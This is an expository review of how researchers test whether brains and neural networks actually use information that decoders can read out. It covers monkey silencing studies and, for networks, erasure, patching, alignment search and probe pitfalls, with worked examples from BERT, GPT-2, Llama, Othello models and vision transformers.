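Silencing an area can leave behaviour unchanged even when the brain has no time to adapt. Suppose x is the evidence about motion, positive for right and negative for left. Two areas each hold a copy, h1 = x and h2 = x, and a later stage chooses right whenever h1 + h2 is above zero. If x is 3, the sum is 6 and the choice is right. Silencing the first area reduces the sum to 3, so the choice is still right. Silencing it doesn't change the choice for any other value of x either, because removing one copy never changes the sign of the sum.

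However, the later stage does use h1. If a researcher leaves h2 at 3 but replaces h1 with its value from a trial when x was −5, the sum becomes −2 and the choice switches to left. Patching therefore reveals a use that ablation misses, but it is much harder in a brain than in an artificial network, because nobody can set thousands of neurons to the values they had on another trial.

If each copy has its own noise, adding the copies together partly cancels the noise, so silencing one should reduce sensitivity to 1/√2 of its previous value, a drop of 29%. Katz and colleagues would very probably have detected a drop that large. But if both copies receive the same noise from an earlier area such as MT, silencing one does not reduce sensitivity.

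A small change to the example produces a deficit that fades. Suppose evidence for right and evidence for left build up separately, and the first total to reach a threshold determines the choice. Silencing one of the two copies of the rightward evidence halves that total and biases the monkey towards the left. If the later stage then doubles the weight it gives to the other copy, the bias disappears while the first copy is still silenced.

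Something like this may happen in MT. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) made neurons in two monkeys sensitive to light, then used weak red light to suppress small clusters of neurons that preferred the same direction of motion. They turned the light on in a random half of trials to compare trials with and without it in the same session.

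In sessions of more than 800 trials, the light at first biased the monkeys against the cluster's preferred direction. During the first 500 trials, the effect equaled a change of 3.5 percentage points in the proportion of dots that moved together. After that it fell to 0.7 points, which was not significant, even though the light suppressed the neurons slightly more than before.

The bias also depended on how long the motion lasted, and was equivalent to 4.7 percentage points for displays shorter than about 350 milliseconds but only 0.6 for longer ones. The monkeys could not tell in advance how long a display would last, and the light suppressed early activity equally in both cases, so any adjustment must have happened within a fraction of a second. Fetsch and colleagues speculate that later areas detect the suppressed activity as abnormal and switch to other sources of information. The evidence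 for this fast adjustment is tentative, because the difference between short and long displays was only marginally significant for choices, and the analysis excluded trials on which the light reduced firing by less than 25%, a cutoff the researchers call arbitrary.

Few neuroscientists doubt that monkeys use MT to judge motion, yet when the researchers analysed each session as a whole, most sessions showed no reliable effect of the light. A null result for a less familiar area is therefore weak evidence that the brain does not use that area.

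Conversely, silencing an area can cause a deficit even if that area did not perform the computation, because its sudden loss may disrupt other areas that depend on it. This is less of a concern for the muscimol experiment on MT, where performance recovered as soon as the motion moved to another part of the visual field.

Researchers can also silence an area that receives signals from LIP, such as the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps trigger eye movements. Stine and colleagues found that the colliculus produced a burst of activity just before a monkey reported its decision, and suspected that the burst ended the decision once the total in LIP was high enough. When they silenced part of the colliculus with muscimol, monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often and took 0.18 seconds longer to choose it, while simple eye movements to that side slowed by only 0.05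 seconds. Activity in LIP also built up for longer, reaching an average of 26.4 spikes per second before the decision instead of 20.6.

This is what we would expect if the colliculus uses the total in LIP and the damage raised the level it needs. The result supports the view that the brain uses LIP activity, and evidence accumulation explains it better than a general neglect of one side does. But the experiment altered the colliculus rather than the activity in LIP. Both areas might instead receive the total from a third, such as the frontal eye field, in which case the activity in LIP could again be a by-product.

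### Choice signals that survive silencing

If feedback produces part of a choice signal, that part should remain when the local neurons stop firing. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues tested this in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) using local field potentials, which partly reflect the input an area receives. They used muscimol to stop the neurons near the electrodes from firing. This weakened the field potential, but they could still compare it with the monkeys' choices.

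They reanalysed 14 sessions from four monkeys. Two had judged the direction of moving dots during recordings from MT, and two had matched shapes during recordings from V4, an area that responds to form. Silencing made both pairs of monkeys worse at their tasks. To compare choice probabilities before and after the drug, the researchers matched stimulus difficulty so that performance was equal.

After the drug, choice probability for signals between 70 and 150 cycles per second fell from 0.521 to 0.501, which is indistinguishable from chance. For signals between 30 and 70 cycles per second, it was 0.526 before the drug and 0.521 after it, a small effect but still reliably above chance. Local neurons that had stopped firing could not have influenced the choices that this lower-frequency signal still predicted.

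Hou and colleagues interpret the surviving signal as a non-causal input, perhaps feedback from areas that form the decision. They say it could also come from variation that MT and V4 share with other visual areas, which might contribute to the choice. In either case, the signal can track the decision even if the local neurons play no part in it.

They interpret the higher-frequency signal, which disappeared, as information that the area sends forward to influence the decision. This interpretation is less secure because signals at these frequencies closely follow the firing of local neurons, so they should weaken when firing stops, whatever the firing was for. If feedback had caused the neurons to fire in line with the choice, that choice signal would have disappeared too. The impaired performance shows that monkeys use MT and V4 in these tasks, but not that they use this signal.

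Slower signals, between 5 and 30 cycles per second, varied from monkey to monkey and partly reflected whether the previous trial had earned a reward. After silencing, all four animals had higher choice probabilities following an unrewarded trial, even before the stimulus appeared. Activity at that point cannot be a response to the stimulus, so recent experience seems to influence both the activity and the choice.

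The choice signals in all three frequency ranges appeared between about 100 and 116 milliseconds after the stimulus, with no reliable difference between them. Timing therefore would not have separated these sources, although researchers often assume that an early choice signal carries evidence forward and a late one is feedback.

Hou and colleagues add that even in MT, where most researchers have found large deficits after silencing, some have found little or none, depending on the task, the stimuli and how they trained the animals. How much a monkey's judgements depend on MT neurons can therefore vary between animals.

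## How is use tested in an artificial network, and how can the test mislead?

Silencing a brain area removes everything its neurons carry, so a change in behaviour does not show which information mattered. In an artificial network, researchers can instead alter the activity along a single direction, leave the rest unchanged, and run the remaining layers on the result. They write the direction as a vector v of length 1, with one number per unit. If h is the network's activity, then v·h (each unit's activity times its number in v, added up) measures how far the activity extends along v.

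### Erasing a direction

To erase a direction, researchers subtract the part of the activity that lies along it:

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

For example, if h = (3, 1) and v = (1, 1)/√2, removing the part along v, which is (2, 2), leaves h′ = (1, −1). Then v·h′ is zero for every input, so later layers no longer receive any information along v. If the network's output gets worse, something along v probably mattered. If nothing changes, the network may not use the direction, or it may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

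Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to test whether a language model needs the grammatical information that probes find in it. They studied BERT, a model from 2018 that predicts words from the words on either side and represents each word with 768 units. A single probe rarely finds every direction that carries a property, so they repeated the erasure:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as a word's part of speech, from BERT's final layer.
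2. Erase the directions the classifier relies on.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains and erase its directions too, until a new classifier can do no better than guessing the most common label.
4. Give the remaining activity to the part of BERT that predicts words, and measure its accuracy.

Erasing any large number of directions could damage the network, so they also erased the same number of random directions. Before any erasure, BERT's word accuracy was about 94%:

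| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Directions erased | Word accuracy after erasing the property | Word accuracy after erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
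| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could easily detect where phrases start and end, yet erasing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Erasing information about parts of speech lowered accuracy far more than erasing random directions did. The result for grammatical relations is much less clear, because erasing them meant removing 738 of 768 directions, which leaves very little of the activity. Accuracy fell by 87 points, but erasing as many random directions lowered it by about 82.

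Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had erased more than they intended. They gave BERT the correct labels as extra input and retrained its output stage. Accuracy returned to nearly its original level or higher for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8%. This check somewhat overstates the recovery, because the same retraining improved accuracy by three or four points even when nothing had been erased.

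They concluded that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the task. The rank correlation across the six properties in the table is close to zero (about −0.09), but with so few properties, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant. The result also depends on how we measure a probe's success. The probe for names was the most accurate, but it beat guessing by only seven points. If we rank the probes by how far they beat guessing, the correlation rises to 0.77. Some of that increase may be because properties with more labels are harder to guess and also require more erasure.

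The phrase-boundary results are better evidence that a network can carry information without using it, but only at the final layer and for words that BERT can see, which it mostly has to reproduce. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, erasing phrase boundaries at the final layer reduced accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than random erasure did. Erasing them in the middle layers had the largest effects. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries before the final layer and only carry the information along afterwards.

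With the word hidden and parts of speech erased, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say" in some sentences. Of the 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks in the test data, BERT predicted a noun or verb for 200 before the erasure and 3,982 afterwards. This is much better evidence of use than a general loss of accuracy, because we would expect these mistakes from a network that has lost information about which part of speech belongs in the gap.

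### Patching, and searching for the direction to patch

With patching, researchers can predict a particular change in the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If patching one part of the network from the first sentence into the second makes the model answer "Paris", that part is probably involved in recalling where a landmark is.

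To patch only one direction, they change the activity on the base input (the Colosseum) so that it extends as far along v as the activity on the source input (the Eiffel Tower):

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v.

Everything at right angles to v stays the same. A common score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of patches after which the network gives the answer the researchers' hypothesis predicts.

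If researchers do not know which direction to patch, they can search for it. Distributed alignment search, developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, starts with a random direction. For each pair of inputs, the researchers work out what the network should answer after the patch if the direction carries the variable. They patch along the direction, measure how far the output is from this answer, and adjust the direction slightly to reduce the error. The network's weights stay fixed. If a variable needs several directions, the method learns a rotation of the whole activity space and swaps some of the rotated coordinates.

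*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes what this search can find that patching single units would miss. Given two pairs of objects, a small network had learned to distinguish cases where both pairs matched or neither did from cases where only one matched. It followed an intuitive step-by-step procedure exactly, but the result of each step was spread across many units.

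The search selects a direction for its effect on the output, so a large effect on the pairs used in the search is expected. Researchers have to test the direction on new inputs, as they would with a decoder. Makelov and colleagues tested on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and found that the search could overfit when its training sentences contained only a few names.

### When a probe gives the wrong direction

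Researchers often take v from a probe instead, because a probe is quick to train. But the weights that best read out a variable can differ from the direction in which the variable changes the activity, as in the earlier example of two voxels. Haufe and colleagues made this point about brain decoders in 2014. An intervention along the probe's weights can therefore test the wrong direction.

In a network where one unit's activity is x1 = s + n (signal plus noise) and another's is x2 = n (noise alone), the best decoder of the signal has weights (1, −1), which cancel the noise. But when s rises by 1, the activity changes by (1, 0), which is the signal's activation pattern. Researchers can estimate this pattern by calculating each unit's covariance with the signal.

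If a later unit computes x1 + x2, its output is s + 2n, so it depends on the signal. Suppose the base input has s = −1, the source input has s = 1, and the noise is zero in both. Patching along the decoder's direction turns (−1, 0) into (0, −1), and the later unit's output stays at −1. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the unit does not use the signal. Patching along the activation pattern gives (1, 0), which correctly changes the output to 1.

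Erasure has the same problem. If s and n are independent and each has a variance of 1, erasing the decoder's direction leaves both units at n + s/2. The later unit's output does not change, and a new probe can still account for 20% of the signal's variance. A second erasure would remove the only other direction and leave no activity. Erasing the activation pattern instead removes the signal in one step and keeps the noise. This difference may help explain why repeated erasure with probes had to remove so much of BERT's activity. However, the activation pattern also includes units that follow other variables that happen to vary with the signal.

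Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that the way researchers fit a probe can make this problem much worse. Ordinary least squares chooses whichever weights give the smallest squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large ones. Along each principal component of the activity, the weight works out as

weight = covariance with the variable / (variance along the component + λ/N),

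where N is the number of examples. With no penalty, λ is zero, and a component with very little variance can get a huge weight.

Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the variable has a variance of 1. The network uses one component, which has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the variable. Another component is unrelated to the variable and has a standard deviation of only 0.01, but by chance its covariance with the variable will typically be about 0.01/√8,000, or 0.00011. Least squares gives the used component a weight of 0.25 and the unrelated one a weight of about 1.1. Ridge regression with a penalty λ of 10,000 reduces these weights to about 0.19 and 0.0001.

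Emneby and colleagues tested this in two networks. The smaller one predicts symbols from a random process with three hidden states, for which they could calculate the correct prediction exactly. The other was Llama-2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. They gave it 8,000 names, each followed by "was born in 19", and probed it for the year of birth. Patching one person's activity with another's should then move the predicted decade towards the second person's. They tried a range of penalties and selected the one that worked best under intervention:

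| Network | Direction from | Error in reading the variable | Error after intervention | Angle to the direction found by alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small network | Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Small network | Alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge regression | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
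| Llama-2-7B | Alignment search | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

The least-squares probes read the variable most accurately, but changing the activity along their directions had almost no effect. In Llama, the error of 13.7 is what the researchers would have got without intervening. Testing on new data revealed the problem in Llama, where the least-squares probe's reading error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. It did not reveal the problem in the small network, where the least-squares probe still read new data about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe, so a researcher who chose between them by accuracy on held-out data would have picked the one that failed under intervention.

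The small network is an extreme case. A single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, which may be little more than rounding error, accounted for over 90% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Llama is more representative, though it is only one language model. To check whether components that do nothing individually might have an effect together, the researchers ran alignment search on the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights. They found no direction that made a difference, but those components accounted for only about a third of the probe's squared weight.

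A penalty does not guarantee that the decoder finds a direction the network uses. In the signal-and-noise example, ridge weights are proportional to (1 + λ/N, −1), so they move from the unpenalised decoder's weights towards the activation pattern as the penalty grows. In Llama, however, an intermediate penalty worked best, and even then the intervention removed only about half the error. It is better to choose the penalty by its effect under intervention, as Emneby and colleagues recommend, than by decoding accuracy. Keeping some examples for a final test would be safer still, but they did not do this in their main analysis.

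### Waking a dormant pathway

An intervention can also change the output along a route that the network does not normally use. Suppose unit h1 is 1 or −1 depending on a variable, unit h2 is always 0, and the output is simply h2. The variable has no effect on the output. Now patch from the input where h1 = 1 into the input where h1 = −1, along v = (1, 1)/√2:

v·h_source − v·h_base = 1/√2 − (−1/√2) = √2,

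h′ = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The patch changes the output from 0 to 1, which makes it look as if the network uses the variable. This happens because v combines two directions with different roles. The h1 direction varies with the variable but is disconnected from the output. The h2 direction can affect the output but is dormant, meaning it doesn't vary across normal inputs. The patch takes the difference in h1 and transfers half of it to h2.

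Makelov and colleagues give a three-unit example in which the patch produces the expected answer. For input x, the activity is (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h2 + h3, so the network copies its input through the third unit. Patching from x = 1 into x = −1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the activity to (0, 1, −1), so the output is 2 − 1 = 1. This matches the output for x = 1, even though the patch left h3, the unit that normally carries the information, unchanged.

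They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The task is to finish a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives some milk to someone. The model correctly chooses "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that parts of layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that later layers use this to choose the other name. A block of 3,072 units in layer 8 lies between those parts and the later layers, and it did not seem to contribute much. The network combines these units into 768 weighted sums, so at least 2,304 directions in the block cannot affect anything later.

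Makelov and colleagues ran alignment search in this block and also in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average:

| What they patched | Block in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
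|---|---|---|
| The direction that alignment search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activity at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot reach the output by itself. Patching all the activity there even strengthened the model's preference slightly. In the residual stream, the effect remained large in all three tests. (Every later layer reads from the residual stream, so no part of it is strictly disconnected. For that column, the researchers removed the part that three important later components cannot read.)

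Makelov and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that the block contains two contributions that normally cancel out and that the patch separated them. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the block had learned. They also expect such directions in every similar block between two communicating parts of a network, and it would be surprising if all of those blocks were involved.

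Wu and colleagues object to calling these results illusions because they think the patches reveal real facts about how the network's activity is arranged. They also note that patching the block made GPT-2 choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, while they routinely get much higher rates in their own studies, around 85% in one case. They therefore think the result shows a failure to find any relevant structure. Their objection is a reasonable warning about relying on partial shifts in a model's preference. It is less convincing for Makelov and colleagues' other task, in which patches did change a larger model's answers about facts, but no longer did so once the researchers removed the disconnected part.

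Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part is an unreliable test, because it can reject a direction that the network uses. They apply the test to h3 in the three-unit network and calculate that a patch from x = 5 into x = 1 then produces 1.8 instead of 5. But their calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than length 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and h3 passes. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, so the test does not distinguish the two. Both pass because only one direction in this network affects the output, and both vectors have a part along it. The test is more useful in GPT-2's block, where 768 directions can affect the output.

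This makes it important to combine several checks. Researchers can patch all the activity at the same location, search in the residual stream, where information cannot bypass the patch, and compare the patched activity with activity that occurs naturally. In the two-unit example, h2 is never 1 on a normal input, so the patched activity (0, 1) should raise suspicion. This activity arises even though the patch copies the source input's real value along v, 1/√2, a practice that Emneby and colleagues argue limits the risk of unnatural activity. Researchers have to check the whole pattern of activity, because each part can be normal even if the combination never occurs.

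Measuring sensitivity without a patch has the same problem. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strongly a language model's prediction error responds to small changes along a probe's directions, compared with random directions. In the two-unit example, such a measure would correctly give h1 a score of zero but would give h2 a high score, even though h2 never varies.

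### Changing too little or too much

Even if researchers have the right direction, the intervention may leave some of the information behind. If the network can still use what remains, its output may hardly change, and they may wrongly conclude that it never used the information. Elazar and colleagues' method removes only what a linear classifier can find. When they erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers evidently reconstructed much of the information from what was left.

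An intervention can also change information other than the target variable. If the network uses that other information, the resulting damage will look like evidence that the network uses the target.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured whether an intervention changes the property it targets and leaves other properties alone. They used validation probes, which they trained on separate data from the probes that guide the intervention. They tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. The correct verb form depends on whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, not on the nearer noun ("keys"). An ideal intervention would change the subject's number in BERT's activity and leave the nearer noun's number unchanged.

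Completeness measures how close the validation probe's prediction comes to the goal:

completeness = 1 − distance between the probe's prediction and the goal.

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the researchers try to make the subject plural and the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 80%, completeness is 0.8. If they try to erase the subject's number, the goal is 50% for each option, and they double the distance so that the score still runs from 0 to 1. If the probe then gives 70% and 30%, completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.2, or 0.6.

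Selectivity measures how little the intervention changes the probe's prediction for the other noun. Suppose the probe's probability that "keys" is plural falls from 90% to 60% after the intervention. The prediction has moved a distance of 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different measure.) The overall reliability score is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an intervention that does nothing gets a low score despite being perfectly selective.

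Canby and colleagues compared six methods of altering a property in BERT's internal representations and found that none was reliable in every layer. Interventions that changed the target property more completely tended to disturb other properties more. Methods that replaced one value with another, such as singular with plural, were far more reliable than methods that erased the property. Linear methods worked better in later layers, and nonlinear ones in early and middle layers. The more reliable methods also had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb.

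This is a good reason to prefer replacing a value to erasing it, though the comparison covers only one model and one simple task. The scores also depend on the validation probes. If a probe cannot read some of the information that BERT can, an incomplete intervention will look complete. Canby and colleagues obtained similar results with linear and nonlinear validation probes, which reduces this worry without removing it. They also trained the validation probes on data in which the two nouns' numbers were independent. Otherwise, a probe for one noun's number could have partly relied on the other's number.

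### Alignment maps that do the computing

Ordinary alignment search only rotates the activity space, so it can find a variable only if the network represents it along some set of directions. If the network represents the variable in a more complicated way, researchers could look for it with a more flexible function, called an alignment map, which transforms the activity into new coordinates. They would swap one coordinate between two inputs and then transform the result back. However, the map may compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the network.

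Suppose a network receives two bits, a and b, and has to answer 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Its first layer only copies them, so h = (a, b), and a later layer compares them. A researcher suspects that the first layer already contains z, the result of the comparison, and uses a map that turns (a, b) into (z, b). The map is reversible because z and b determine a.

If the base input is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), the map turns them into (1, 1) and (0, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (0, 1), which the inverse map turns back into the bits (1, 1). These bits are equal, so the network answers 0, as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. This works for every pair of inputs, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, even though the map, not the first layer, compared the bits.

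Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, a researcher can match any network perfectly to any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complex. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activity, so the activity identifies the input. Another is that each possible output can be produced by some pattern of activity, so the map can include one that gives the required answer.

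Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. They used flexible maps on language models with random weights and reached 100% accuracy at choosing between two names. They also obtained near-perfect matches with small trained models that could not do the task. Earlier work with linear maps had found the algorithm easier to locate in the first layer of small networks that judge whether pairs of objects match. This difference between layers disappeared with more powerful maps. A perfect score from such a map is therefore not evidence that the network uses the variable.

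Researchers can guard against this by fixing the type of map in advance and running the same search on networks with random weights. If the random networks match equally well, the score does not reflect anything the trained network learned. Sutter and colleagues also found that as a language model's training progressed, simpler maps were enough to reach a perfect score. Comparing how complex a map each network needs may therefore be more informative than comparing their best scores.

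Using only linear maps avoids the trivial matches, but it could miss variables that a network represents nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that represent sequences of symbols in a clearly nonlinear way, but says that nobody had yet found a nonlinear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. That makes linear maps a reasonable place to start in such models, though researchers who mostly search with linear maps are unlikely to find the exceptions. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy would justify a more complex map.

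## Which decodable variables do artificial networks turn out to use?

In a few artificial networks, researchers have both decoded a variable and changed the activity that carries it. The best evidence that a network uses what a probe finds comes from work on a board game.

### The board behind a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the player then flips the trapped discs to their own colour. A player has to know the colours of the discs on the board to tell which moves are legal. A list of past moves does not give the colours directly, because later moves may have flipped any disc.

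Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello with a legal move. They did not give it the rules or the layout of the board. Its input was only a sequence of moves, each written as one of 60 symbols that stand for the squares where a player can place a disc. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games does not explain this accuracy, because the error rate on test games was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

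They then trained probes to report whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time:

| Network | Linear probe, error at best layer | Nonlinear probe, error at best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the random one. The nonlinear probe did far better on the trained networks, but the probe itself might have worked out the board from the moves. The moves are also partly recoverable from the random network, yet there the nonlinear probe did little better than the linear ones. This control is helpful but not decisive, since a trained network might preserve the moves more cleanly than random weights do.

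Li and colleagues tested for use by keeping the probe fixed and adjusting the network's activity until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. If the network uses this information, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. They took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones missing. Over 1,000 altered boards that could occur in a real game, the average error was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. Over 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. An illegal move counts twice because it takes the place of a legal one, so an error of 0.12 is about one wrong move in every 17 boards.

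The experiment compared the intervention with no intervention, rather than with random changes of the same size. That matters less here than usual, because random changes are very unlikely to produce the legal moves for a particular board, let alone for one that legal play could not reach. The intervention is also unlikely to have activated a dormant pathway, since that pathway would have to implement many of the rules of Othello.

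The researchers also altered one square at a time to measure how much each affected a predicted move. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect if it had learned something about strategy.

A simpler intervention could easily have failed to show this. In one example, the researchers flipped the represented colour of a disc in one layer, but the next layer restored the original colour because it could still draw on unaltered activity from earlier moves. Repeating the change in five successive layers worked best.

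*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) studied the same trained network and, as its title indicates, reported linear representations. This is compatible with the poor results of the earlier linear probes. Suppose the network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move (+1) or to the opponent (−1). To get the disc's colour, we must multiply this number by another that depends on whose turn it is. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which can recover the first number but not the colour, just as it could not recover the encrypted message in the earlier example. A linear probe can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong version of a variable.

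Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned similar features of the board, and report matching these features to the board without supervision with up to 99% accuracy. This makes it less likely that the original result was a quirk of one network, but it does not test whether the models use these features.

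### Information in the wrong place, or at the wrong time

The same information can affect the output in one layer and have no effect in another. A vision transformer, for example, divides a picture into patches and processes each patch as a "token", a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. In each layer, tokens can take in information from one another. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the whole picture, and the network normally bases its answer on this token alone.

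In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes, which it did with 100% accuracy. They trained linear probes to read the count from single tokens, and patched tokens between pairs of pictures. In the simplest case, one picture contained objects A and B, and the other contained only A.

Probes could not decode the count well from any token in the early layers. Patching B's token into the picture without B changed the answer from 1 to 2, presumably because it added an object.

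In the middle layers, patching the token for A had the same effect, even though both pictures contained A. The token must have carried some information about the total, but probes on object tokens were much less accurate there than in later layers. In the final layers, these probes were more than 90% accurate, yet patching the object tokens no longer changed the answer.

The result for the final layers partly follows from the network's design. The answer depends only on CLS, so nothing in an object token can affect it after the tokens last exchange information. The object tokens may contain the count simply because information spreads to every token.

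The middle-layer result is more surprising, but it may conflict less with the probe results than it seems to. The probes had to distinguish ten counts, while a patch only needs to push the answer up or down. In one test with a source picture of three objects, patching the token of the shared object moved the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. A signal this rough could influence the answer even if a probe couldn't read the exact count from it. The probes also had only 750 training pictures for 768 inputs per token, so they may have overfitted and missed some information in the middle layers.

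CLS showed the opposite mismatch in the middle layers. Probes read the count from it with more than 90% accuracy, but patching it did not change the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that object tokens were still sending information to CLS at this stage. If so, later layers may have overwritten the patched count, much as the Othello network restored a flipped disc, and the failed patch does not show that the network ignores the count in CLS. Patching CLS and the object tokens together would be a better test. Huang and Chang found the same general patterns in 20 pairs of pictures, but they tested only one trained network.

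A language model also shows a mismatch between layers. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether models trained on both text and images use something they learned from images when they answer text-only questions. In Chameleon-7B, they calculated the difference between the average text token and the average image token, and erased this direction while the model answered two kinds of question. Navigation questions ask whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, and Boolean questions ask whether a logical expression is true.

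A linear probe identified the kind of question from the model's activity with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers, but the effect of erasing the direction depended strongly on the layer. At layer 5, erasing it reduced accuracy on navigation questions by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on Boolean questions by 5.6. At layer 20, it changed navigation accuracy by only 0.8 points. None of 101 random directions matched the effect of the real one.

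But the probe and the intervention tested different things. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the probe only needed to detect differences in vocabulary, such as "left" and "forward" in one task and "True" and "and" in the other. Its perfect score was therefore not evidence of spatial reasoning at any layer. They then trained other probes on navigation questions alone. At layer 5, one of these distinguished endpoints ahead of the start from those behind it with 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer.

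The drop in navigation accuracy is also hard to interpret. The questions have only two possible answers, so a model with no spatial information should still get about half right by guessing. In two of the researchers' other tests, Chameleon-7B scored 41% and 47% before any ablation, and a fall of 27.6 points from either score would leave it below 20%. Perhaps the ablation also stopped the model from giving a usable answer to many questions. The control task does not rule this out, because its Boolean questions call for a different form of answer. The result shows that the direction matters at layer 5, but it is weaker evidence that the model lost spatial information.

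### Directions that read well and directions that matter

Even in the right layer, erasing the direction a probe relies on may do very little. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a small network that solves puzzles by updating two internal states, one high-level and one low-level, over 16 rounds. On Sudoku, linear probes on the high-level state in the last round detected with about 88% accuracy whether a digit clashed with another in its row, column or box. But erasing the probes' directions had only a small effect, comparable to that of erasing random directions.

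The network uses the high-level state as a whole. Setting it to zero in every round lowered the proportion of correct cells by 19.3 percentage points. Replacing it in the last round with the state from a different puzzle lowered that proportion by 66.7 points and shifted the answer towards the other puzzle.

Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the probes' directions have no special causal role. This is a fair description of the directions they tested, but the network might still use information about clashes. When they trained the same probe several times, the cosine between the resulting directions (1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles) was about 0.71. If each direction is a common underlying one plus independent error, its cosine with the common direction is √0.71, or about 0.84. Erasing it would then leave

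√(1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.54,

or just over half the size of a signal along the common direction. Later rounds could still read what was left. For some maze variables, the directions barely agreed at all, so an ablation could miss almost the whole signal.

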